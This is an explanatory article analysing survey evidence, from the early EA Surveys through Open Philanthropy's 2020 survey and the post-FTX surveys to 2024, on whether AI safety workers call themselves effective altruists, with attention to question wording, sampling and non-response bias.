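# Do AI safety workers call themselves effective altruists? The survey evidence

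## What the surveys would have to measure

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money and career. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, among people who wanted to know which charities did the most good per dollar. They compared causes by asking how much was at stake, how few people were already working on the problem, and how much one more person or dollar would help. Some of them asked the same questions about advanced AI and concluded that it was a problem that could affect everyone, and that very few people were working on it.

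AI safety is the field that tries to reduce severe risks from AI. An AI safety worker here means anyone whose salary or grant pays for that work, whether in technical research, governance, or recruiting and training more people to do it. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace the field's intellectual roots to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The field did not begin as an EA project, but EA supplied many of the recruits and much of the money. The EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours steered graduates towards AI safety, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, became the field's main funder. Bo and colleagues also record other scholars' complaint that the field's ties to EA, to longtermism (roughly, giving great weight to the far future) and to the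 online rationalist community made it ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. Whether that complaint still applies depends partly on how many people in the field have those ties.

The EA name became a liability in November 2022, when FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, could not return its customers' deposits and filed for bankruptcy within days. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use those deposits, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He was the most famous effective altruist. He had said that he went into finance to give the money away, a career plan that EA organisations had promoted, and his charitable fund had been making grants for AI safety in 2022. The movement lost a major donor, and its critics could now ask whether its habit of judging actions by how much good they could do had made the fraud easier to excuse.

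People inside the movement took the damage seriously. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited staff from several leading EA organisations to join a working group on the movement's choice of causes. According to *Update on cause area focus working group*, the members also gathered a little evidence on how the collapse had changed important audiences' views of EA. Meanwhile, many people in AI safety stopped using the name or began calling themselves "EA-adjacent", meaning that they had contact with EA or agreed with it but did not count themselves as members.

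This makes any change after 2022 hard to interpret. Some of it could be relabelling, where a researcher stops calling herself an effective altruist without changing her views or how she spends her time. It could also be a composition effect, where the share of effective altruists falls because newcomers come from outside EA, even though no individual's answer changes. Some people in EA wanted something like this second change. The post *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* tentatively argues for AI safety growing within the machine learning community while EA grows in other directions.

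### Label, engagement, belief and employer

"Is she an effective altruist?" can mean at least four things. It can be about what she calls herself. It can be about engagement, meaning how much she reads EA material, goes to EA events and takes part in EA organisations. It can be about belief, for instance whether she agrees that one should choose a cause by comparing results. Or it can be about whether her employer pays her with EA money.

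Ruth, an invented example, is an engineer at a small AI safety nonprofit. She chose the job after comparing causes the way EA recommends, and she gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities. She went to EA Global, the movement's main conference, in 2019 but has not been to an EA event since, and she now reads perhaps three EA articles a year. Most of her employer's budget comes from a funder with EA roots. If a colleague asks whether she is an effective altruist, she says "adjacent, I suppose". Ruth would score high on belief, low on current engagement, and in the middle on the label, and her employer would count as EA-linked. Her manager could score the opposite on belief and engagement if he goes to every EA conference to recruit but thinks the philosophy is mostly wrong.

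Employer is the easiest of the four to observe from outside, so it is a tempting shortcut. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running table of grantmakers on the EA Forum, lists $400 million in AI safety giving in 2025 from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that November), $60 million from Longview Philanthropy and $30 million from Macroscopic. Some money appears in more than one row, but not enough to change the comparison. Whole organisations depend on Coefficient's funding. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient helped the AI safety group Redwood Research get started and still funds it.

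Still, funding source is a poor way to identify effective altruists. It would count every engineer on a Coefficient Giving grant, including those who have never read anything about EA. It would also miss every effective altruist on a safety team at a large AI company, where salaries are paid with money from customers and investors. It is also unclear which funders should count. Coefficient Giving (2025) said its new name better suited a funder and adviser that works with many donors, a description that doesn't fit an organization set up to fund a single movement. The mix of funders is also changing. According to the bulletin, the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and is expected to give $250 million in 2026.

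### Three ways to ask

Even when a researcher cares only about the label, the wording of the question can change the answer a lot. Here are three items from surveys of EA and neighbouring communities, with the answers Ruth might honestly give. The LessWrong census is a survey of the rationalist community around the LessWrong website.

| Item | Possible answers | Ruth's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
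| An early EA Survey: "Could you, however loosely, be described as 'an Effective Altruist'?" | Yes or no | Yes |
| LessWrong census, 2023: whether respondents consider themselves members of Effective Altruism | No, sorta or yes | Sorta |
| EA Survey, 2019: how engaged respondents are in the EA community | Five levels, from none to high | Level 2 for the past year, level 4 if 2019 counts |

The yes/no item is easy to answer yes to. "However loosely" encourages a yes from anyone with a connection, and "be described" makes the question about what somebody else might reasonably call Ruth rather than what she calls herself. A person who firmly rejects the label could still answer yes in good faith. The label also discourages some people from answering yes, for a reason unrelated to FTX. "Effective altruist" sounds like a compliment, and some generous people would not claim it for the same reason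 they would not announce that they are good.

With "sorta" as an option, Ruth no longer has to round herself up to yes or down to no, but whoever reports the result has to decide how to count her. Suppose that of 100 respondents, 20 choose yes, 40 choose sorta and 40 choose no. One writer can correctly report that 20% are effective altruists, and another that 60% are at least partly so. The figures don't show how the 40 in the middle would have answered a yes/no question, so a yes/no result from before 2022 and a three-way result from after 2022 can't establish a trend.

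The engagement scale instead measures how involved someone is with EA. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the EA Survey, gave respondents a description of each level. People at the lowest level have heard of EA but have not engaged with its content or ideas. Mild engagement means a few articles, talks or events, or about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website. Moderate engagement means, for example, subscribing to the 80,000 Hours podcast or regularly attending a local group, and considerable engagement means, for example, attending an EA Global conference. None of the descriptions includes calling oneself an effective altruist, so Ruth's manager, who rejects the philosophy, would still land near the top.

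Two other features of the scale matter for AI safety workers. First, its measure of activity includes a little belief, because the description of moderate engagement also mentions sometimes considering EA principles in decisions about careers or donations. Second, the descriptions take the form "I've engaged", with no time limit, so Ruth can truthfully pick level 4 based on one conference in 2019. Someone who left the community in anger after FTX could do the same, so the scale is a poor way to detect departures unless respondents take it to be about the present.

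### Three kinds of error

Even a well-worded question can give misleading results if the survey's recruitment channels do not reach part of the population, a problem called coverage error. In a proposal for the 2024 EA Survey on Manifund, a site where projects raise money, the organisers planned to recruit respondents through EA forums, social media, local EA groups and partner organisations. These channels are sensible for finding members of the EA community but poor for finding an AI safety engineer who stopped reading the forum and left her local group in 2023, and a survey of AI safety workers would need answers from people like her. The organisers also planned to check whether results differ by recruitment source. That check can show whether forum readers differ from members of local groups, but not how people whom none of the channels reach would answer.

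Surveys of experts can have the same problem when the invitations go out through personal networks. Justen, Base and Li, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), surveyed AI safety experts and got 19 responses. They cautioned that the results show what experts "well-known to experienced CEA employees" think, not what the whole field thinks. That limitation might be tolerable for a question about the merits of some research agenda, but it makes such a sample nearly useless for measuring ties to EA, because being known to EA staff is itself one of those ties.

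Non-response bias arises after the invitations go out, if the people who answer differ from those who don't. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. Its own analysis describes the survey as opt-in and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. This is plausible, since a former fellow who has left the field has little reason to fill in a form about research output. The survey had no item on EA. If it had, the skew would probably have affected those answers too, though it is hard to say in which direction. Alumni who stay in touch may be more at home in EA circles than those who lose contact, or they may just be the ones with good news to report.

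Some people who answer a survey don't answer quite candidly. Social-desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that looks best to whoever may see it, and it need not involve lying. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one participant recalled feeling "a little uneasy" about giving genuine probabilities in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers. The same person had noticed, after two conversations with people who might find high numbers off-putting, that they had unintentionally given uncharacteristically low chances of transformative AI within ten years.

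If respondents can shade a probability to look good, they can surely do the same with a label tied to a scandal. EA is awkward to ask about because the flattering answer depends on the audience. A grantee who thinks a funder with EA sympathies may see the form has a reason to say yes, while a policy adviser who worries about a leak to a journalist has a reason to say no. Anonymity should weaken both pressures if respondents believe in it, but in a field this small, a job title and a city may be enough to identify someone.

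### The survey that would answer the question

To find out directly how AI safety workers identify, researchers would survey a random sample of them from company safety teams, nonprofits, universities, governments and independent grantees. They would ask each person, in confidence, to choose between "effective altruist", "EA-adjacent" and "neither", with separate questions about engagement, belief and employer. To learn what FTX's collapse changed, they would ideally have answers from the same people before and after November 2022. Unless someone asked at the time, the next best option is to ask people what they would have said in October 2022 and rely on them to remember honestly.

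Nobody appears to have published such a survey, even without the comparison over time. One difficulty is that there is no agreed list of AI safety workers to sample from. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) is an attempt to count the field's organisations and full-time staff, covering those that focus on the safety of highly capable AI or contribute significantly to it. One reader replied that it was missing dozens of organisations that do at least some AI safety work. Researchers must decide who belongs to the field before they can measure what fraction of it is EA, and relying on EA networks to decide will make that fraction higher.

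Recent surveys of AI safety workers have mostly covered topics other than effective altruism (EA). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and sorted them into AI safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. A survey of EA ties would need that sort of occupational detail, but this one covered what the experts believed about AI risk and which arguments moved them. MATS reported its alumni's publications, funding and employers, but no result on EA.

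The survey by Bo and colleagues may come closest to what is needed, but it has no question about EA. It reached 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. This recruitment route, outside the EA community's own channels, is rare and valuable. The questionnaire covers research area, education, sector, role, country, years of experience and views on research with human subjects. A question about EA would have produced a useful figure, though not one for the whole field. The sample includes fairness and ethics researchers whom few people would call AI safety workers. About 71% of respondents were in academia, and only seven of the 93 worked in industry, where the big company safety teams are.

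## Before 2022: early EA Surveys and Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Some people who agreed with effective altruism (EA) were already saying in 2018 that they weren't effective altruists, years before FTX collapsed. The evidence from this period comes mostly from surveys of the EA community, which reached many people who cared about AI risk but weren't designed to sample AI safety workers. It is still a useful baseline, because an AI safety researcher who says today that she agrees with much of EA but isn't an effective altruist may have reasons unrelated to FTX.

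### Agreeing with the ideas without taking the name

In May 2014 a team from two groups in the movement, .impact and Charity Science, released an online survey of effective altruists. Hurford, Reese and colleagues report in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that 1,146 people answered whether they could, "however loosely", be described as an EA. Of these, 813 (70.9%) said yes. The analysis treats all 813 as people who considered themselves members of the movement, which is a generous reading given how loose the question was.

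Nearly half of the 333 people who said no had never heard of effective altruism, so their answers don't show that they rejected the label. Among the 966 respondents who had heard the term and answered both questions, 171 (17.7%) said no. That figure is the better guide to how many people knew about EA and declined the label. Eleven people had never heard of effective altruism but still said that they could be described as effective altruists, which suggests how little it took to answer yes.

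Still, a no in 2014 could mean that someone thought EA was wrong. To find people who accept the ideas but not the name, a survey needs separate questions about each. Whetstone's *EA Survey Series 2018* used three yes/no questions, which asked whether respondents were aware of EA, whether they broadly subscribed to its basic ideas, and whether they could, however loosely, be described as effective altruists. It classed the 2,582 people who said yes to all three as "identifiers", and the 302 who said yes to the first two but no to the third as "subscribers". About 10% of those who accepted the ideas therefore rejected even a loose version of the name.

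The identifiers and subscribers were similar in age, gender, ethnicity and employment. They differed in how long they had been around and how much they did. (The Giving What We Can pledge in the table is a promise to give away at least 10% of one's income.)

| | Identifiers | Subscribers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Involved in EA before 2014 | 21% | 9% |
| Belong to a local EA group | 33% | 7% |
| Volunteer for an EA cause | 32% | 14% |
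| Have taken the Giving What We Can pledge | 33% | 5% |
| Rank climate change as the top cause | 13% | 19% |
| Rank AI risk as the top cause | 16% | 9% |

Subscribers may be newcomers who will take up the label once they have spent more time in the community, as Whetstone suggested. Or they may have been a separate group that was growing as more people heard about EA without joining anything. It isn't possible to distinguish between these explanations using a single year's answers.

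The last row is the most relevant to AI safety. If the percentages apply to everyone in each group, about 413 identifiers and 27 subscribers put AI first. Subscribers would then be about 6% of the people who put AI first, compared with 10% of the whole sample. So in 2018, EA Survey respondents who put AI first were slightly more likely than respondents overall to call themselves effective altruists. This is weak evidence about AI safety staff, because it rests on only 27 subscribers and people who rank AI as the top cause may work in other fields.

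### Why 10% is probably too low

Some readers of Whetstone's post thought that "identifier" was too strong a word for people who had said only that they could be described as effective altruists. One recalled a couple of years when they could have been described as an effective altruist but didn't identify as one. Another at first felt a kinship with the subscribers, but realised on reading the questions that they would have been counted as an identifier. This reader was on the fence about being an EA, but volunteered regularly, so other people would certainly call them one. They also suggested that the link with volunteering might run the other way, with volunteers saying yes because they know that other people call them EAs.

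A different reader objected to the noun, for reasons that had nothing to do with a scandal. They would answer no however much they donated, because a yes seemed arrogant and implied that people outside the community were less effective and less altruistic. Yet they thought the community did a great deal of good and were glad it existed.

At least two of these readers would probably have moved from yes to no if the question had been "Do you call yourself an effective altruist?" A stricter question would therefore have produced a bigger gap, and wider recruitment probably would have too. According to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2018 Series*, the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, EA London, Animal Charity Evaluators and the blogger behind Slate Star Codex helped distribute the survey. In the discussion of *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022), David Moss of Rethink Priorities gave an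 example of the usual invitation, which asks people to take part if they think of themselves, "however loosely", as effective altruists. If the 2018 invitations were worded like that, they may have put off people who disliked the label.

Before analysing the answers, the organisers also removed most of the remaining people who rejected effective altruism's ideas or the label. The main demographic report in the *EA Survey 2018 Series* began with 3,537 people and kept 2,607 valid respondents who identified as effective altruists. In 2019 Rethink Priorities again left out anyone who said no to either the question about ideas or the question about the label, to keep the results comparable with earlier years. This excluded about 360 people, roughly half of whom never finished the survey. Of those who rated their engagement, about 105 chose the middle level and only about 24 chose "no engagement",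 so many had evidently been listening to effective altruism podcasts or going to meetings.

This filter makes the early EA Surveys easy to misread. The 2019 dataset, for example, excludes anyone who declined the description "effective altruist". Every AI safety worker in it therefore accepted the description, so the data can't be used to estimate how many AI safety workers do so overall.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had 2,166 valid responses, included a statement about feeling part of the EA community, and 61.6% agreed with it. The other 38% disagreed or were somewhere in the middle, even though they had chosen to take an EA survey. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may have understood "part of" in many different ways. Someone in a town with no EA group, for example, could call themselves an effective altruist without feeling part of the community. The 38% therefore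 can't be combined with the 17.7% from 2014 and the 10% from 2018 to show a trend.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of longtermist workers

Open Philanthropy came closer to sampling AI safety workers. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed people who did "longtermist priority work" or were interested in doing it. The phrase loosely meant the work that the funder's longtermist staff considered most important, which in practice was mostly work on risks from advanced AI, biosecurity, and building the EA and related communities. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* explains that the funder wanted to know which organisations, books and groups had helped these people into their careers, so that it could make better grants. The survey's main purpose was not to measure how many of them were effective altruists.

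Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran the survey, chose the invitees by asking well-connected people in technical AI safety research, applied AI, biosecurity and several other fields to recommend others whose careers looked especially valuable. As a test, Open Philanthropy told these advisers that they should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping each person they recommended. They should also be willing to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being magically shut out of the field. Zabel then went through the suggestions, using her own judgement and the opinions of colleagues and other advisers.

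Rose and Zabel generally invited people with valuable careers whose prospects, in their own or their advisers' view, had risen since mid-2017. Invitees also had to know EA ideas and communities well enough, or have a close enough relationship with the funder or someone else in the community, that a long and personal questionnaire would not seem strange. A few invitees did not meet every condition.

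Open Philanthropy sent 242 invitations to its 2020 survey, where possible from someone the recipient knew, and offered $200 to each person who finished, payable to them or to a charity of their choice. Although Rose guessed that the questionnaire took a typical respondent about three hours, 217 people completed it, or about 90%. By comparison, when Hurford and colleagues messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the EA Facebook group in 2014, offering a chance to win $250, 28 replied.

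Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to do in the medium term. The "AI technical" and "AI policy" groups are the closest to AI safety workers, though the policy group included some work on the policies of private companies. A third AI group covered forecasters and people at AI companies who didn't fit the other two. About 15% of all respondents had clear interests or experience in more than one area, so Rose had to use judgement to place them. Many others went into an "unsure" group, partly because the respondents were fairly young. Because the groups were based on likely future work, a student who planned to join a safety team could count as "AI technical" without having done any paid safety research.

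### Engagement in a group chosen for it

Rose and Zabel copied the engagement question word for word from the 2020 EA Survey to compare the answers. The question used the five-level scale from the 2019 EA Survey. Going to an EA Global conference is an example of level 4. People at level 5 are heavily involved, perhaps leading a group or working at an EA-aligned organisation, and rely a great deal on EA principles.

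Rose charted the answers from both surveys and described Open Philanthropy's respondents as "much more engaged". This looks like a strong result, since many of the EA Survey's respondents were already quite engaged, with about 49% putting themselves at level 4 or 5 in 2020. But Rose explained that the selection process favoured engaged people. The comparison also covers the whole pool, including respondents whose job was to build the EA community and who were almost certain to score high.

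Level 5 is also harder to interpret for AI safety staff. An engineer at a safety nonprofit with EA funding might choose it because she considers her employer "EA-aligned", even if she has no other involvement in EA. Her answer would then reflect where she works more than what she calls herself.

The share of respondents who skipped another question hints at how many stood at some distance from EA. Rose reported that about 90% rated their satisfaction with the EA community, with an average of about 7.5 out of 10. Respondents were asked to rate the EA community in particular, not adjacent ones, and were invited to skip the question if they didn't have much of a relationship with it. Some of the other 10% or so were probably outsiders, but others may just have been tired by then. Those who answered weren't necessarily members either, since a person can have a relationship with a community without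 belonging to it.

Open Philanthropy chose people partly for their EA ties. This is the survey's main flaw, and the expert survey by staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism has the same one. Imagine two fields with 1,000 AI safety workers each. In the first, 800 people have close ties to EA, and in the second, 300 do. The rest have none. A funder asks its contacts in each field for names. The contacts mostly know people with EA ties, so in both cases the funder invites 90 people with ties and 10 without, and everybody replies. Both surveys put the share with EA ties at 90%, so the funder can't tell from the replies whether the true share is 80% or 30%.

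This is why the 90% response rate doesn't help much in estimating how common EA ties were in AI safety. It limits only the bias from people who ignored the invitation. Rose suspected that people closer to the EA community were a little more likely to answer, and noticed that the 25 people who didn't reply seemed somewhat more likely to be on the fringes of the funder's social network. But the much larger group of AI safety workers whom no adviser mentioned never had the chance to reply.

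Open Philanthropy acknowledged most of this. Rose described the people under study as "influenced by EA/EA-adjacent ideas" and believed that the survey had reached a substantial fraction of them. That may well be right, but it applies only to people who had already been influenced. Rose also called the data mostly "success stories", because people whom EA had driven away entirely would not have ended up in the pool. Very recent arrivals were scarce too. On average, respondents had first heard of these ideas in 2015, and Rose estimated that people often took two to four years to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. A machine learning researcher who took up AI safety in 2019 after reading technical papers, and who knew nobody in EA, would have been unlikely to be invited for almost all of these reasons.

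### "EA/EA-adjacent" as a name for ideas

Open Philanthropy's use of "EA-adjacent" can also mislead anyone looking for early evidence about the label. Rose and Zabel coined "EA/EA-adjacent ideas" for the questionnaire. They defined it as a cluster of ideas, from the previous 10 to 15 years, about doing an outsized amount of good: using a substantial part of one's resources for this, thinking hard about how, and paying attention to the scale of the consequences. They meant to include longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks, and rationalist thinking about how to improve the world, but not older utilitarian writers such as John Stuart Mill.

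Under Open Philanthropy's definition, an AI safety researcher who wants to prevent a global catastrophe is working with "EA/EA-adjacent ideas" even if she has never described herself as EA-adjacent. The definition also puts EA and adjacent ideas in one category. This is convenient for a funder that supports both, but it means the definition can't distinguish effective altruists from people who are merely adjacent.

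In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, Rose and Zabel asked respondents to think of everything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, including things outside EA, and pick the four most important factors. Rose judged that about 45% to 50% of the 867 factors listed were clearly related to EA/EA-adjacent ideas and communities. That is a large share, given that respondents could also list families, schools and temperament. But it is a share of factors and can't be converted into a share of people. A respondent who listed 80,000 Hours, medical school, a supportive family and an open mind would add one EA factor and three others, whether or not she called herself an effective altruist.

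## After FTX: what EA community members said they did with the label

FTX collapsed during the 2022 EA Survey. Rethink Priorities had announced the survey on 31 October, and the news about FTX broke over about ten days in early November. In December it worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to add a section on the crisis, and offered a separate link to people who had already finished the main survey. When both closed on 1 January 2023, 1,012 people had answered the new section and another 300 had used the link.

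Of these 1,312 people, 38% agreed that the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly, according to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Only 25% agreed that it had given them concerns about EA's principles or philosophy, and 66% disagreed.

Some people, then, were pulling back from the name without having new doubts about the ideas. At least 13% of respondents had become more reluctant to associate with EA in public but did not report concerns about its principles. That is about a third of the 38% who had become more reluctant. The published results don't show how far the two groups overlapped, so the 13% figure assumes that everyone with concerns about the principles was also among the 38%. If some were not, the figure would be higher.

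58% of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations, 55% about the community and its norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations. Someone could keep all her beliefs about doing good and still avoid the name because she no longer trusted the people who spoke for it. The 38% probably includes people like her as well as people worried about their reputation with employers.

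The 38% who agreed may include people who still used the label, because the statement was about becoming less likely to associate with EA publicly. A person who used to mention EA on her website and at parties, and now mentions it only on her website, could agree. A person who had never told anyone about EA had nothing to cut back on and would probably disagree. The statement also didn't cover what people still called themselves in private.

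The subject of FTX doesn't seem to have put many people off answering. About 80% of those offered extra questions about FTX answered them, compared with about 83% who had agreed to answer other optional questions before the crisis. The survey's timing may matter more. One reader expected that the results would have been significantly worse in March 2023, when people knew more about what had happened.

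### A year later

The same team surveyed the community again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. This survey was much smaller, with 398 respondents, but it included a more useful question, about what people had stopped doing.

| Change in behaviour | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting EA projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
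| Stopped engaging with online EA spaces | 6.8% |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA ideas or projects | 6.3% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 5.5% |
| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4.3% |
| Stopped donating to EA projects | 2.5% |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. With a sample this small, chance alone could move the 31% by four or five percentage points in either direction.

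The first row is the clearest evidence of relabelling in any of the EA community surveys, because people who chose that answer were also saying that they still promoted the ideas or projects. The survey team's later analysis supports this reading. Most of the other changes were common only among people whose satisfaction with the community was below the midpoint of the scale, and dropping the name was more common than those changes at every level of satisfaction. People who dropped the name were more likely than others to have paused their promotion of EA, but somewhat less likely to have made the other changes, such as leaving online spaces or no longer donating. Most of them therefore don't seem to have been leaving the community.

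Someone might recommend "high-impact careers" to a student, or talk about "existential security", without mentioning the movement that popularised the idea. This is probably easier in AI safety than in most of EA, since the field has its own name. A researcher who used to say that she worked on AI safety because she was an effective altruist can now say only that she works on AI safety.

The 31% may also understate how common it was for people who had once used the name in conversation to stop, because the total includes respondents who had never promoted EA or had never called it that.

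Respondents' engagement with EA changed less than their use of the label. Compared with a year earlier, 39% were at least slightly less engaged, 29% were more engaged, and 31% reported no change. The 10-point gap between less and more engaged could plausibly be as small as 3 points or as large as 18. The comparison was with December 2022, after FTX had failed, so someone who withdrew over the collapse that November and hadn't changed since would have reported no change.

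By this time people had possible reasons besides FTX for avoiding the name. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for any dissatisfaction with the community, 13% named FTX as a very important one. About 4% named the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and 3% named scandals involving harassment. Others had complaints that predated these events, including the 16% who said that EA's excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason. Few AI safety workers would share that last reason for distancing themselves from EA.

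In the follow-up survey, the team could also compare how some respondents remembered their earlier attitudes to EA with the answers they had given in late 2022, after the collapse. On average, they had rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.4 out of 10 at the time, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of a later month, when more details were out and they felt worse. Either way, a survey that asked AI safety workers today what they had called themselves in October 2022 would have the same problem.

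### Longtermists as a stand-in for AI safety workers

Neither set of published results has a breakdown by occupation. Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *EA Survey 2022*, note that the main survey did not ask respondents to describe their careers that year, so nobody can identify the AI safety staff among them. The closest substitute is respondents' views on causes.

Rethink Priorities scored respondents to its December 2022 questions on how highly they rated longtermist causes (AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks) and, separately, global poverty and mental health. People with higher longtermist scores were less inclined to agree that they had become less likely to associate with EA publicly, while those with higher poverty and mental health scores were more inclined to agree. The same pattern held for concerns about EA's organisations, leaders, norms and principles.

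Longtermists may have held on to the name because they liked the community better to begin with. This seems more plausible than the explanation that they were more involved in it, since more engaged respondents were no more or less likely than others to report pulling back in public. Sleegers and Moss found that people who put longtermist causes further ahead of other causes were more satisfied with the community (a correlation of 0.25) and more likely to expect to be in it three years later (0.29). Both relationships remained after they controlled for engagement, age, gender and several other characteristics, but they are modest. A correlation of 0.29 means that differences in cause priorities account for about 8% of the variation in how likely people thought they were to stay.

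This would suggest that fewer than 38% of AI safety workers pulled back in public only if they were like other longtermists, and they may not be. A retired teacher who donates to pandemic prevention could get the same longtermist score as an engineer on an AI company's safety team, and so could a student who finds the arguments about AI convincing but plans to become a doctor. The engineer may also have more to lose than either of them by using the label, if her job involves officials or journalists who dislike EA.

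Looking only at people who rate AI risk highly would not help much in identifying AI safety workers. In the 2024 EA Survey, around 70% of respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, but only 29% said their main approach to doing good was working full time on an impactful cause, which could also be malaria or farmed animals. Most respondents who were worried about AI therefore can't have been AI safety workers.

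On the label question, the published results also give only a chart of average scores and the direction of the difference between longtermists and others. They don't give the percentage of longtermists who had become less likely to associate with EA. The follow-up's results don't break down the 31% by cause. Longtermists may have been reluctant to say in December 2022 that they were distancing themselves from EA, but as quick as anyone else to drop the name over the following year.

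### The 2024 EA Survey

The next full survey opened in December 2024 and had 2,078 respondents. By then, Rethink Priorities had dropped the early surveys' separate questions about EA's ideas and the label.

The survey invitation had also changed. The usual 2022 wording addressed people who thought of themselves as effective altruists, while *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited people who broadly identified with EA or were at all engaged with the community. The new wording included, for example, an AI safety researcher who rejected the label but went to EA conferences. This improves coverage, but it makes taking part in the 2024 survey even weaker evidence that someone calls herself an effective altruist.

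The survey question closest to the label asked how comfortable people felt telling others about their involvement with EA. On a five-point scale, 53% answered above the midpoint. The other 47% were neutral or uncomfortable, which is a lot for people who had volunteered to fill in an EA survey. Respondents were more comfortable bringing a friend to EA spaces, with 70% above the midpoint on a seven-point scale. Rethink Priorities asked both questions for the first time that year, so we can't know whether people were more comfortable before FTX. Discomfort could also have older causes, such as not wanting to seem preachy about charity.

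On most other measures, respondents in 2024 were much like those in 2022. Average satisfaction with the community was 7.11 out of 10, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. About 86% thought they were likely to still be involved in three years, compared with 84% in 2022. The averages for more and less engaged respondents imply that roughly 55% placed themselves at level 4 or 5 of the engagement scale, about the same as in 2022.

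Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them. In 2024, 35% of respondents thought AI risk should be a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty, and the most engaged respondents rated AI risk more highly than the rest did. If anything, EA's priorities moved closer to AI safety during the two years when many people stopped using the EA label.

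In 2024, however, people's expected chance of staying in EA no longer varied much with how highly they rated AI risk, although those who rated it highly were still more satisfied with the community. The comparison with 2022 isn't clean, because Sleegers and Moss used a score that combined several causes that year. But the 2024 result is another reason to be careful about assuming that people who care about AI are especially loyal to EA.

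No later wave of the survey fills the gap. *Effective Altruism Survey*, the EA Forum's index of the series, lists reports on the 2024 data published as late as December 2025, but none from a 2025 survey. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there hadn't been one. The survey team had said it planned a smaller survey for 2025 and the next full one for 2026.

### Why fewer people answered

The 2024 survey had about 42% fewer respondents than the 2022 survey, which had 3,567. One reader of the results guessed that many left-wing members had left over the recent scandals. The survey team checked this by looking at people who took part in both years. Left-wing respondents from 2022 were about as likely as centrists to take part again, and some of those who did had moved from the left to the centre-left. This is evidence against the reader's explanation, though it doesn't show that nobody left.

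The 42% fall also looks less dramatic next to earlier years. The 2024 total is close to that of 2020, so 2022 looks unusually high. Effective altruism had plenty of money and publicity for most of 2022, and the survey may have included many people with a passing interest who would have drifted away even without a scandal.

The 2022 survey was also open for longer, about nine weeks. The survey team announced the 2024 survey on 9 December and planned to close it on 31 December, although it said it might extend the deadline. The planned three weeks included Christmas, which left local group organisers little time to remind people to respond.

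Weaker promotion may have played some part. The team wrote in its Manifund proposal that the EA Infrastructure Fund had covered only half the cost of the 2024 survey and that the department had no general funding for such projects. The money was partly for distributing the survey. The largest channels still brought in many respondents in 2024, with 29% coming from direct emails, about 19% from 80,000 Hours, and about 15% from the blog Astral Codex Ten. Without the same breakdown for 2022, it isn't clear which of them had shrunk.

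Survey fatigue is plausible too. The December 2023 follow-up came after the 2022 survey and its FTX questions, and Rethink Priorities' *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment* offered respondents a second questionnaire, of up to half an hour, as soon as they had finished the first. The team kept the follow-up short because it worried about tiring people out. It had permission to contact about 1,600 earlier respondents, and even if all 398 replies came from that list, only about a quarter of those people answered. On the other hand, the main part of the 2024 survey took only about ten minutes, and people who had taken part in 2022 could have some of their old answers filled in.

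Some of the fall surely reflects people leaving, or at least doing less. The best outside evidence is *Building sustainable momentum*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA's conferences and online forum. It describes moderate decreases in engagement with CEA's programmes throughout 2023 and 2024, followed by growth of 20–25% in 2025. A moderate decrease is hard to reconcile with the community losing two-fifths of its members. Most likely, a short survey window and an unusually high total two years earlier made a real decline look larger than it was. But CEA's figures count people who use its programmes, whatever they call themselves, so they don't measure how many kept the label.

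The two surveys also reached mostly different people. The team could have recognised about 3,200 of the 2022 respondents in 2024, because they had logged in or left an email address, but roughly 77% of them did not reappear. Many had presumably missed the survey, ignored it or used a new address. Still, the team could match only about 730 of the 2,078 people in the 2024 sample to 2022 respondents, so the stable averages for satisfaction and engagement are weak evidence of how individuals changed.

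### The people who left

These surveys all probably missed AI safety workers who had left the EA community but kept their jobs. The December 2022 questions went to people who were taking the EA Survey or had just taken it. The follow-up went to earlier respondents who had agreed to further emails, and to readers of the EA Forum.

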